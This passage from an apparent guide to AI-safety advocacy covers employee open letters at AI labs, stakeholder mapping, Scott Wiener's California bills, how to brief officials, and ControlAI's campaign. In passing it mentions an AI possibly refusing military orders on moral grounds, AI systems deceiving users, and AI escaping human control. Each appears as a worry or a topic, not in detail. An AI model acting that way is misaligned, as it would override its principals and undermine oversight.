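More than 100 Google AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Less than two weeks later, Dean was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. In the terms used earlier, he had gone from ally to champion. Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made a similar appeal to their own employers,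 according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI then signed a contract for "all lawful" uses. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. A legal expert who compared the published portions of OpenAI's and Google's contracts found that OpenAI's seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, while Google's contained only statements of intent. OpenAI's staff may therefore have won some protection, although customers were pressing for the same thing and much of the contract is secret.

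### Why signatures can be anonymous

About half of the early signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" withheld their names. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, verified that every signatory worked at one of the two companies. Allowing anonymous signatures while verifying employment solves a problem that keeps many letters from getting started. The first few people to sign take most of the risk, because a manager can single out five employees much more easily than five hundred. If everyone waits for others to sign first, nobody signs, even if they all agree with the letter.

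Allowing anonymous signatures can greatly increase the number of employees who sign a letter. Take a hypothetical letter that 550 employees support. Fifty will sign regardless of what others do, 200 will sign once there are at least 100 signatures, and the other 300 will sign once there are at least 250. If all signatures must carry names, the letter stops at 50. Now suppose that half of the 200 are willing to sign anonymously from the beginning. The count reaches 150, which is enough for the rest of the 200 to sign and bring it to 250. The last 300 then sign as well, although nobody has changed their mind about the letter's contents.

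Verification matters because later signatories have to believe the count. If they treat each anonymous signature as worth half a named one, the letter in this example stalls at 250. Employees also have to trust the organisers, who hold a list of names that an employer might want. An anonymous signatory can't explain the letter to a journalist or raise it in a meeting, so a campaign still needs some people to sign first under their own names.

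Employees who privately want to slow down can also act on it more safely after a count is published, because they all know that others want the same and that the others know it too. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, made this argument when he signed the next large letter. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies, in China as well as the United States, see that the rest also want to slow down.

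### Pacing the Frontier

That letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In a few sentences, it states that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that society might need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools to slow down together don't exist. Its only request is for the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

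Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported and helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It had 1,134 signatories by the end of launch day, so nobody had to be the first to sign publicly. A copy of the list saved that evening by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

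The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety. Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders also signed. Jacob Coxon signed too, but his resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more public attention.

The letter's wording allowed people to sign for quite different reasons. In a favourable analysis, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the letter asks for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, uses the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause", and leaves the worst dangers unstated. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, wrote that he feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm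 than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter's wording was too soft. He argued that "emerging risks" could mean anything from a hacked company to the end of humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. A franker version would have given officials a clearer idea of what the signatories feared, but Sawyer and Hadfield might not have signed it.

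Other critics doubted the request itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The letter says the effort has to be international, which leaves open whether China would join. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies "could just stop".

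OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI added that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work that the US government would lead. Anthropic said the letter was consistent with its own research.

Much happened in the following weeks, but little of it was what the letter had asked for. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei called for a slowdown and sought an exemption from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate one. Altman backed him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Days later, he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam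 Altman*). This partly concedes Sinofsky's point. The dated commitments in the White House accord did not include an international effort or tools for pacing.

| | Project Maven (2018) | We Will Not Be Divided (2026) | Pacing the Frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Drop a Pentagon contract | Keep refusing two military uses | Support tools for pacing AI |
| Who would have to act | Google | Google and OpenAI | The US government |
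| Signatures | Thousands | Nearly 1,000 | 1,134 at launch, later 1,324 |
| Leaders' response | Resisted, then gave way | Altman agreed, but both companies signed contracts | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Result | Contract lapsed; pledge lasted until 2025 | OpenAI promised to renegotiate; Google did not change course | Promises from companies; no pacing tools in the accord |

The number of signatures doesn't explain these results. The best-received letter didn't ask the companies to give up anything right away. The other two asked them to turn down a customer. Of those, only the Maven letter succeeded, at a time when Google could refuse the Pentagon without much fear of punishment.

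### Staff pressure or company strategy

Executives signed *Pacing the Frontier* too, so the letter may not have put pressure on them at all. It may mainly have made a company position look like a movement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before its employees signed, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Both companies might gain from rules that smaller rivals would find harder to meet, and asking the government for tools is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

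The share of anonymous signatures fits this view. It was about half in the early count for "We Will Not Be Divided" but under a quarter for *Pacing the Frontier*, as one would expect if signing the second letter carried little risk. But the letters also involved different companies and subjects, and opposing the Pentagon may feel more dangerous than opposing a competitor.

Other facts don't fit so well. On the day Zhao and dozens of other Meta employees signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Those employees were clearly not carrying out his strategy. Most of Anthropic's staff did not sign, even though their chief executive was at the top of the list. A count in thezvi's analysis, which used LinkedIn for the number of employees, put the share who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.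 The companies may have had different reasons for welcoming or tolerating the letter.

Some evidence that could settle this is already public. The list gives the employer of each anonymous signatory, so anyone can work out what share of each company's signatories hid their names. If that share is much higher at Meta than at Anthropic, signing probably meant defying management at Meta and agreeing with it at Anthropic. The companies' lobbying reports may also show whether they asked Congress for anything like the tools in the letter.

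The drafts would help more, because they could show whether the nonprofits and ordinary employees wrote the request and OpenAI only adjusted a phrase, or OpenAI supplied the request and employees added their names. The organisers also know when each person signed, so they could check whether signatures in a team rose after its manager signed.

The best evidence would show that a company made a real sacrifice because its staff asked it to. Altman's promise to slow down could become such evidence if OpenAI delays a planned training run. Even then, the Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation or Amodei's call could have persuaded him, and only internal messages like those in the Brockman dispute could show which did.

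## Finding potential allies inside an institution

To find allies, it is usually better to start with a particular decision and identify who has a part in it than to start with a list of signatories. More than 800 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names, but their signatures don't show whether they have a part in that decision, and the people who do may never have signed anything.

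### From a decision to a list of names

The first step is to name one decision and its date, because "better AI policy" is too broad a goal to work out whom to approach. In the earlier example of a ministry's guidance on incident reporting, an advocate might want the 72-hour deadline in the text before it goes to other departments on 1 March. Only a few people can add or remove the deadline, and some of them may leave before March.

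Next, the advocate lists who drafts the text, who advises on it, who signs it and who can veto it. One way is to draw the text's route from first draft to signature and write down everyone who handles it. *Understanding stakeholders and political networks* (Piron and Mwamba, 2026), a British government-funded guide for diplomats and aid workers, recommends including people without a formal role. It also lists a minister separately from the ministry's civil servants, because their interests differ. It suggests 20 to 30 names for a national reform, but a piece of guidance probably needs fewer than ten.

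The third step is to look for public signs of interest: speeches, questions asked in committee, past votes, publications and career history. Speeches and votes are often weak evidence, because staff write most ministers' speeches and parties decide most votes. A vote against the member's own party is more informative, as is a second question six months after the first. Civil servants leave fewer public signs, so their earlier careers matter more. For example, an official who spent five years in aviation safety has probably already thought about reporting deadlines.

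Trusted contacts can explain who listens to whom. Asking them whose objection would make the director reopen a draft works better than asking who is influential, which tends to produce a list of job titles. It helps to ask several people separately, since each may know only one part of the institution.

The next step is a short first conversation, perhaps twenty minutes, about how the ministry plans to handle the guidance. Preparing the briefing is a separate job. Even a short conversation carries some risk. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), estimates that only three or four people in the executive branch may matter on an issue, and they all know each other. A commenter on his post added that one organisation's poor work could end other organisations' access without anyone telling them why.

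Finally, the advocate watches whether the official makes some effort, such as forwarding a note to the drafter, correcting a mistake in it or suggesting a date for another meeting. An official who calls the idea fascinating but then does nothing for two months is probably not an ally, at least on this issue.

### Three tools for keeping track

Policy organisations have developed tools for this work, mostly in international development. The Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank, uses a matrix that places people by alignment and interest. Mendizabal's *The Alignment, Interest and Influence Matrix (AIIM)* defines alignment as whether someone agrees with the approach, and interest as whether they are putting time or money into the issue, for or against. A team using the matrix circles the most influential people in one colour and those it can reach in another. It then draws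 an arrow for each priority person to show a specific change in behaviour it hopes to see.

Separating alignment from interest is useful because an official who would agree but hasn't thought about the issue needs a different approach from an active opponent. The matrix in Piron and Mwamba's guide uses interest and influence instead, so it puts a minister who strongly opposes a reform under "low interest", along with people who don't care.

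Mendizabal also suggests writing the evidence for each placement on the back of the sticky note. If there isn't enough evidence, the name stays outside the matrix as a reminder to find out more. MERICS's *The Alignment, Interest, Influence Matrix (AIIM)* (2026), a worksheet from a German think tank that studies China, likewise tells users to record their reasons. Without those reasons, people can later mistake a guess for a fact.

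Net-Map, set out in Schiffer's (2007) *Net Map Manual*, uses interviews to show who influences whom, which the matrix doesn't show. The interviewer and the participant draw the people involved and the different kinds of links between them, such as giving advice or money. *Tool 11*, a short guide to the method, describes how they then stack checkers pieces next to each name to make "influence towers". The towers make it easy to ask why, for example, a junior adviser has a taller one than the minister.

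A Net-Map drawing shows what participants believe, according to *Net-Map* (2024), an account in the journal GAIA. For example, a company lobbyist may overrate the influence of officials who take lobbyists' calls. If two participants disagree sharply about the same adviser, the advocate should look into the disagreement before relying on either drawing.

A champion scorecard records what someone has done. *Champions and “Champion-ness”* describes one that Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro developed at the Aspen Institute. The aid charity CARE used it to track members of the US Congress it had taken to see development projects. Each kind of action gets a score from 1 to 5, according to CARE's *Advocacy Scorecards* (2021). Asking for information scores low, speaking publicly scores higher, and drafting a law or lobbying colleagues scores highest. The consultancy Itad found that a small organisation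 can track about 30 champions this way.

The scorecard works best for politicians, because their actions are public. A civil servant who quietly changes "30 days" to "72 hours" might score nothing. The scorecard also can't show what caused a change. CARE warns about this, but then concludes from the scorecard of one congresswoman who had travelled to Tanzania that "clearly our advocacy work paid off". She may have accepted the trip because she already cared about the subject.

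Mendizabal, CARE, and Piron and Mwamba illustrate their tools with examples, but none of them compares teams that used a tool with teams that didn't. For a decision involving eight people, a sheet of paper may work as well as any of these tools.

### Eight officials, scored two ways

Suppose the advocate finds eight people with a part in the incident-reporting guidance and scores each from 1 to 5 on how much authority they have over the text, how closely they work on it, how open they seem to a shorter deadline, and how long they are likely to stay. On the last criterion, a 1 means they will probably leave before the ministry decides. The minister and the minister's adviser both get a 1 on it because the prime minister is expected to reshuffle the cabinet in February.

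| Official | Authority | Closeness | Openness | Time in post | Sum (rank) | Product (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director who signs the guidance | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 16 (1) | 125 (3) |
| Junior drafter | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 (2=) | 160 (1) |
| Minister's adviser | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 15 (2=) | 100 (4) |
| Head of the legal team | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 14 (4=) | 80 (5) |
| Testing institute's liaison officer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 (4=) | 128 (2) |
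| Minister | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 (6=) | 45 (8) |
| Chief scientist | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 (6=) | 60 (6) |
| Finance ministry official | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 (8) | 48 (7) |

Adding the scores ranks the director first, because high scores in three areas make up for a closed mind, while multiplying them ranks the junior drafter first, because one very low score pulls down the whole product. Multiplying is usually more accurate for finding allies. A director who won't consider the idea is no help, however long they stay. The drafter has little authority but can make 72 hours the default. Michael Guhin had a similar role in 1969, when he handled the drafts on germ weapons for Kissinger.

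The liaison officer is a broker, trusted by both the companies and the director. The table scores each official separately, so it understates this person's value. If the liaison officer could raise the director's openness from 1 to 3, the director's product would triple to 375, far above anyone else's, while the sum would rise only from 16 to 18. An advocate might therefore meet with the liaison officer first, even though the drafter has the higher score.

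Changing a single score can change these rankings. If the drafter's openness is really a 3, the product falls to 120, below both the liaison officer's and the director's. If the prime minister postpones the reshuffle and the adviser's score for time in post rises to 4, the adviser's product rises to 400. The scale is also arbitrary, since nobody can say that a 4 for openness is exactly twice a 2. The table is mainly useful for showing which guesses the advocate should check first. Piron and Mwamba recommend a quick update after elections and reshuffles, and a short review every quarter.

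The advocate can't ignore someone just because they rank low. The head of the legal team ties for fourth by sum and comes fifth by product, but could still block the deadline. The advocate needs to know what the lawyers would object to, and the drafter may be able to say.

### How Scott Wiener became a champion

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which became law a year later. In an interview for the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that people he trusted, including some who worked at AI companies, had asked him to talk about AI safety. He then went to dinners and salons where guests worried that the government was relying on companies' non-binding promises.

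*SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a less formal approach. Someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to Wiener, and she worked out her pitch on the drive to his office. A few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart. The blogger accepts that the salons mattered too.

Wiener's record would have given an advocate some reason to approach him. He had written California's net neutrality law and led efforts to loosen housing restrictions (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). This suggested he was willing to regulate technology companies and persist through long political fights. A search for legislators with AI expertise could easily have missed him.

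In 2023 Senator Scott Wiener published an outline bill, SB 294, which his office described as a framework for safety testing, disclosure and liability. He texted the link to people he expected to like it and people he expected to hate it, including venture capitalists, and got very little response. Before introducing SB 1047 in February 2024, he sent a draft to several more people. Some told him it looked reasonable, and some of those later opposed it. He thinks people weren't paying much attention. They may also have changed their minds once the bill became publicly contested.

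Three organisations co-sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice (a youth group) and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted a public computing cluster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco in Congress. The bill still passed both chambers, with a final Senate vote of 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it.

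Supporters of the bill had won over most of the legislature but not Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. He objected that it covered only the largest models. The Astral Codex Ten post, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, instead blames the veto on wealthy donors close to him, such as the investor Ron Conway, but offers little direct evidence. If the post is right, a list of government officials would have missed someone the governor listened to.

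Wiener began SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the computing cluster and whistleblower protections. He then added recommendations from a working group that Newsom had set up after vetoing the earlier bill. By Wiener's account, the group included two opponents of SB 1047. Newsom would have found it harder to reject the advice of his own experts. The new bill also asked less of companies. SB 1047 would have made them liable if they skipped safety testing and something went wrong, while SB 53 mainly requires them to be open about what they do. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

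Wiener called the fight over SB 1047 "exceptionally painful" and said he had lost supporters over it. When he ran for Pelosi's seat in 2026, she endorsed his opponent, although it isn't clear that AI was the reason. He also gained powerful backers, including Public First Action, which gets much of its money from Anthropic and spent more than $3 million supporting him. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that opponents criticised the spending, and that he replied the group supported him because he was the first lawmaker to pass AI regulation.

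Wiener won a tight race, but Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety bill, had lost his primary for Congress earlier that year. Other legislators therefore can't easily tell whether taking up AI safety will help or hurt them.

Wiener now wants Congress to act within its first 100 days. He is calling for a federal regulator, limits on the computing power used for AI development, and a block on self-improving AI systems until strong safeguards exist. But he will be a freshman, and *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) questions how much power he will have over AI. On a scale like the one above, he might keep a 5 for openness while his scores for authority and closeness fall. An advocate who kept focusing on him out of loyalty could overlook a committee aide with more say over the text of a bill.

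### Where searches go wrong

It is easy to mistake politeness for agreement, as the people who called Wiener's draft reasonable show. Bohr made this mistake with Roosevelt. Officials are polite to most visitors, and praise is the quickest way to end a meeting. A small, specific request, such as asking an official to forward a one-page note, helps to avoid the mistake because even a refusal is a clearer answer than praise.

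Another error is choosing allies by job title. In an invented example, Piron and Mwamba map 14 people and groups with a stake in a farming reform. The president's advisers have no formal power over farm policy but rank third for connections, because they link the president to international organisations. Choosing by connections alone can also be a mistake, since a well-connected adviser may have no view on reporting deadlines.

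Advocates also tend to look for allies among people who already share their outlook. Charbel's organisation found that the vast majority of likes on its LinkedIn page came from its own community, so anyone choosing contacts from those likes would mostly have met people who were already convinced. In early 2026, a search for officials worried about superintelligence would probably have missed Scott Bessent, who came to AI oversight through banks and payment systems.

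Relying on one party is especially risky in the United States. Wiener is joining a Democratic majority, but a Republican president can veto its bills. Even a party that controls both Congress and the presidency can lose the next election. An advocate should look for Democratic and Republican allies at the same time, before the issue becomes associated with Democrats. Nunn worked with Lugar, a Republican, and possible Republican allies now include Jay Obernolte, who worked on a federal AI bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The two allies don't need to agree on much else, and one might care about cyberattacks while the other cares about workers.

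### Limits on the search

A file on eight officials, with notes on what they believe and whom they listen to, can start to look like surveillance. Advocates should use only information that is public or that people have volunteered for this purpose. They can fairly use a speech or an old article, but not an official's medical history, family problems or private social media posts, even if a mutual friend mentions them. Piron and Mwamba remind readers to follow data protection law in what they write down and store. In the EU and the UK, officials can usually ask an organisation for a copy of the information it holds about them, so it is sensible to write every note on the assumption that its subject will read it.

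When they first make contact, advocates should also say who they are, who pays them and what they want. Someone who presents a lobbying effort as academic research may get more candid answers, but an official who finds out will stop trusting them and may warn colleagues. Asking a contact to find things out without saying who wants to know carries the same risk.

Advocates should not ask for confidential material, including unpublished drafts, internal test results or the names of colleagues who disagreed in a private meeting, because the request alone can put an official's job at risk. Questions about process, such as when a consultation closes or which team handles legal review, are usually safe. If an official offers a document they may not be free to share, the advocate should ask whether they have permission before opening it.

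## Preparing and giving a briefing

A politician who agrees to a meeting about AI often knows little about it and has nobody to ask. Members of the UK House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mostly with constituents' problems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using a chatbot for simple tasks. She works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a global ban on superintelligent AI. Civil servants may know their own field much better, but they are just as busy. With either audience, the briefer has well under an hour to explain a problem and ask for something.

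### From the request to the follow-up

Preparation starts with finding out what the person is working on. Anyone can search Hansard, the record of debates in the UK Parliament, for what a member has said about a subject. Civil servants leave no such record, so the simplest approach is to ask their office what would be useful that month when arranging the meeting.

The briefer then picks one risk that is part of the person's job, which takes some discipline because people worry about very different things. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a US House subcommittee held on 16 April 2026. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about pornographic fakes of real people, and a third feared that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop US forces from using lethal force.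 Each would make a reasonable briefing for the right person, but twenty minutes is too short to cover all three.

One page is enough for the note. A good model is the sheet that the political scientist Adam Zelizer gave to American state legislators in an experiment. The one reproduced in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), on a scholarship bill, covers the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. The note should include the cost, which advocates are often tempted to leave out, because an official will have to find it out anyway. The argument also has to be simple enough to repeat because, as García Martínez points out, parliamentarians who support a campaign must explain why in their own words, and will be reluctant to speak about anything they can't remember.

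The note should state how strong the evidence is and what nobody knows yet. It also helps to cite people the listener already respects. When García Martínez raises the risk of human extinction, she hands over a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and lets the parliamentarian read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it. When some reply that the executives are exaggerating to attract investors, she mentions signatories without that motive, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the dangers.

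The briefer should ask for something the official can do alone, or nearly alone. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident and asked for answers by 1 October. He didn't need a majority to do this. A junior official can't send a letter like that but may be able to add a question to a form. The briefer should also decide beforehand what to concede. If the official likes the question but wants different wording, the briefer should usually accept it.

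After the meeting, the briefer sends what the person asked for, ideally the same day. A forty-page report is little use to an official who wanted the name of someone who has tested these models. When officials don't reply, it is often only because their inboxes are full. García Martínez followed up with parliamentarians repeatedly and says none got angry and some thanked her. She also ends meetings by asking whether a colleague might be interested. Notes help the briefer remember what to send, but García Martínez once took them so frantically that the parliamentarian became uneasy.

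### A note for a finance official

Suppose a campaigner has a meeting in late May 2026 with the finance ministry official who oversees the reliability of payment systems, and has drafted this:

> Advanced AI poses catastrophic and possibly existential risks to society, including the financial system. Experts are increasingly alarmed, and safeguards are falling far behind capabilities. We urge the ministry to act decisively before it is too late.

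The official might agree with every word and still have nothing to do. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, began to press for action on AI after banks warned him about payments, so the campaigner could start there. The questionnaire, the date and the organisation in this version are invented:

> **AI and urgent software fixes at payment operators**
>
> Some AI models can now find unknown flaws in common software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic has given its model Mythos only to selected organisations for this reason. Tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable. Attackers with such a model may need much less time to exploit a flaw, so an operator that takes two weeks to install an urgent fix could be exposed for most of that time. We don't know how well these models would do against operators' own systems, which differ from the software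 in the tests, or how quickly operators here install fixes. Could you add one question to the questionnaire that goes to operators on 1 July: "How long do you take to install an urgent security fix, and who can approve one at a weekend?" The question would take each operator about an hour to answer and needs no new powers. We can send alternative wording by Thursday. Two charitable foundations pay for our work, and we take no money from banks or AI companies.

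The uncertainty strengthens the request here, because the question would fill one of the gaps. The request is also for a change to a form the ministry already sends out, the kind of change American cities adopted most readily.

The rewritten note leaves out the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which may be what the campaigner cares about most. The official could conclude that AI safety is a branch of computer security. If the official asks what else worries the campaigner, an honest campaigner would briefly mention this risk and offer to discuss it later.

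### How the same meeting could go wrong

The campaigner might overclaim, for instance by saying AI will shut down the payment system within a year. The official would probably pass this to the ministry's security team, who would find that nobody had tested the models on a payment system. The official would then have a reason to check everything the campaigner sends. García Martínez's later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recommends admitting when a subject is outside one's expertise and saying how certain each claim is. Members of parliament deal with people trying to influence them all day, so sounding confident doesn't impress them much.

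Jargon is harder to notice, because the person using it no longer hears it as jargon. "Frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" need a plain explanation, and so do ideas that seem obvious to anyone in the field. Many parliamentarians assumed that if an AI system deceived its users, an engineer must have programmed it to. García Martínez therefore explains early on that developers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Another parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She suggests asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm, which is better than repeating the warning more forcefully.

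A briefing can also contain too many requests. In 2025 ControlAI wanted an independent regulator, three kinds of licence (for training large models, for computing power and for some applications), and the power to ban several kinds of AI behaviour. leticiagarcia (2025) listed these in reply to a question under the forum copy of García Martínez's first post, which was a good place for such a list. In meetings, ControlAI mainly asked parliamentarians to support one short statement. A commenter on the same page passed on civil servants' advice to make one key point, or at most two, and to explain things as if to a twelve-year-old, even when briefing the junior minister responsible for the subject.

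The most common mistake among people who see their job as raising awareness may be failing to make a request. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the problem, adding that someone could go home "very aware" and still not know. She now mentions next steps much earlier. At the April roundtable, members asked whether AI companies were good actors, and the law professor Spencer Overton told them that voters expected lawmakers, not companies, to protect the public, according to SecurityWeek. That may have reminded members of their duty, but they would still have needed to hear which bill or letter to start with.

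### Three ways to approach a meeting

The co-founder of CeSIA, the French AI safety group, describes three stances a briefer can take. He began with what he calls the "bazooka", which means delivering prepared talking points without spending much time on what the other person needs. People do this when they assume they will get only one meeting. They may be right, and the approach sometimes works, but an official who isn't persuaded may not want a second meeting.

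Later he acted as a useful assistant. In this role, the briefer listens to find out what the official is struggling with that month and helps, even if the subject is not the briefer's main concern. The briefer might make an introduction, or tell the official in a short note that a measure is politically safe because another government document already contains the same idea. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to what the briefer cares about. By then the briefer has become a trusted adviser and can be much more direct.

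He chooses based on how many chances there are. A parliament has hundreds of members, so a bad meeting with one of them does little harm. In the executive, a bad meeting could alienate everyone who matters. About 70% of CeSIA's work is now private memos and letters to a single policymaker. In 2025 he wrote in a comment to leticiagarcia that CeSIA was seriously considering ControlAI's method for France and the rest of Europe. A year later he leaned against it, though if he had three times as many staff, he would put a third of them on something similar.

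A briefer can help with other things first if the decision is six months away, but not if their contact leaves in three weeks. Another drawback of the assistant's role, which he acknowledges, is that someone who keeps making themselves useful and never mentions the danger becomes a sycophant. Private advice also gets little outside correction. It seems sensible to decide in advance when to raise the main concern, for example at the third meeting, whether or not the official has asked.

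### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI took nearly the opposite approach. It had no contacts in the UK Parliament when it started in late 2024, so it wrote to as many members as it could and spoke openly about human extinction. Staff and members who saw its campaign statement early on told García Martínez that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had publicly supported the statement. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. Of the 140, 42% were for members of the Commons, 35% for members of the Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By then, more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties supported the statement. Andrea reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the organisation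 as a whole had briefed over 200, some presumably abroad.

Support grew faster over time. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win because each took a risk alone. The number of supporters then rose steadily with the number of briefings. Once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began to introduce colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. Constituents were also writing to their MPs through ControlAI's website. In December 2025, several MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and articles. In January 2026, the House of Lords debated the subject twice, once on an international moratorium, and peers repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans.

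Andrea writes that ControlAI's work led to the two Lords debates and to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where ControlAI staff testified. The link to the debates is plausible, because ControlAI had spent a year briefing peers. García Martínez is more cautious and also credits the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. We can't tell how many of the debates' speakers would have become interested without a briefing.

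In the United States, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. The briefing figure includes staff, so it isn't comparable to the British one. ControlAI keeps its message just as fixed, asking for a ban on superintelligence and declining to support measures that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. No single member of Congress can grant a global ban, but members can back a bill. By autumn 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning one, along with a briefing for colleagues from both parties.

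### What a signature shows

The British statement reports that leading scientists and chief executives have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. It doesn't mention a ban, so signing it doesn't imply support for one. A Labour member could sign it to ask their own government to keep its word, and a Conservative could sign it to embarrass that government.

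A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction", which experienced people had thought impossible. That is a reason to doubt a handful of staffers who advise softening a message. But a signature doesn't show that the signer wants superintelligence banned or would vote for a bill that their party opposed. Some signers could not vote on a UK-wide law because they sit in the devolved legislatures.

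People with no interest in AI presumably turned the meeting down, so the success rate of one in three among those briefed can't be assumed to hold for Parliament as a whole. If roughly 25 people had signed after 70 briefings but more than 100 after 140, either the later briefings worked much better or many people signed for other reasons, such as a colleague's example. García Martínez's account suggests both. A question to a minister six months later, in the member's own words, would be better evidence of a lasting change than the signature.

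### What happened when researchers chose whom to brief

Campaigners brief people who agree to see them, so it is hard to separate the effect of a briefing from the interest those people already had. In two groups of experiments, researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random who got the information.

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the national association of Brazilian municipalities. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at the association's 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An experienced local instructor explained what studies had found about such letters, without jargon or statistical tables, showed a template and took questions. The mayors left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had received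 an invitation phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminders.

About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%, so about four more municipalities used them for every hundred mayors invited. The true effect of attending could be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. Tax officials' beliefs also became more accurate, although only the mayors had attended. Hjort and colleagues suggest that the printed summary helped the information spread.

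In a separate experiment on reactions to research, 764 Brazilian officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though less than statistical theory would recommend, and about a quarter didn't change their minds at all. A briefer can therefore expect officials to give a finding somewhat more weight if they hear that it rests on thousands of cases, but can't expect to persuade everyone.

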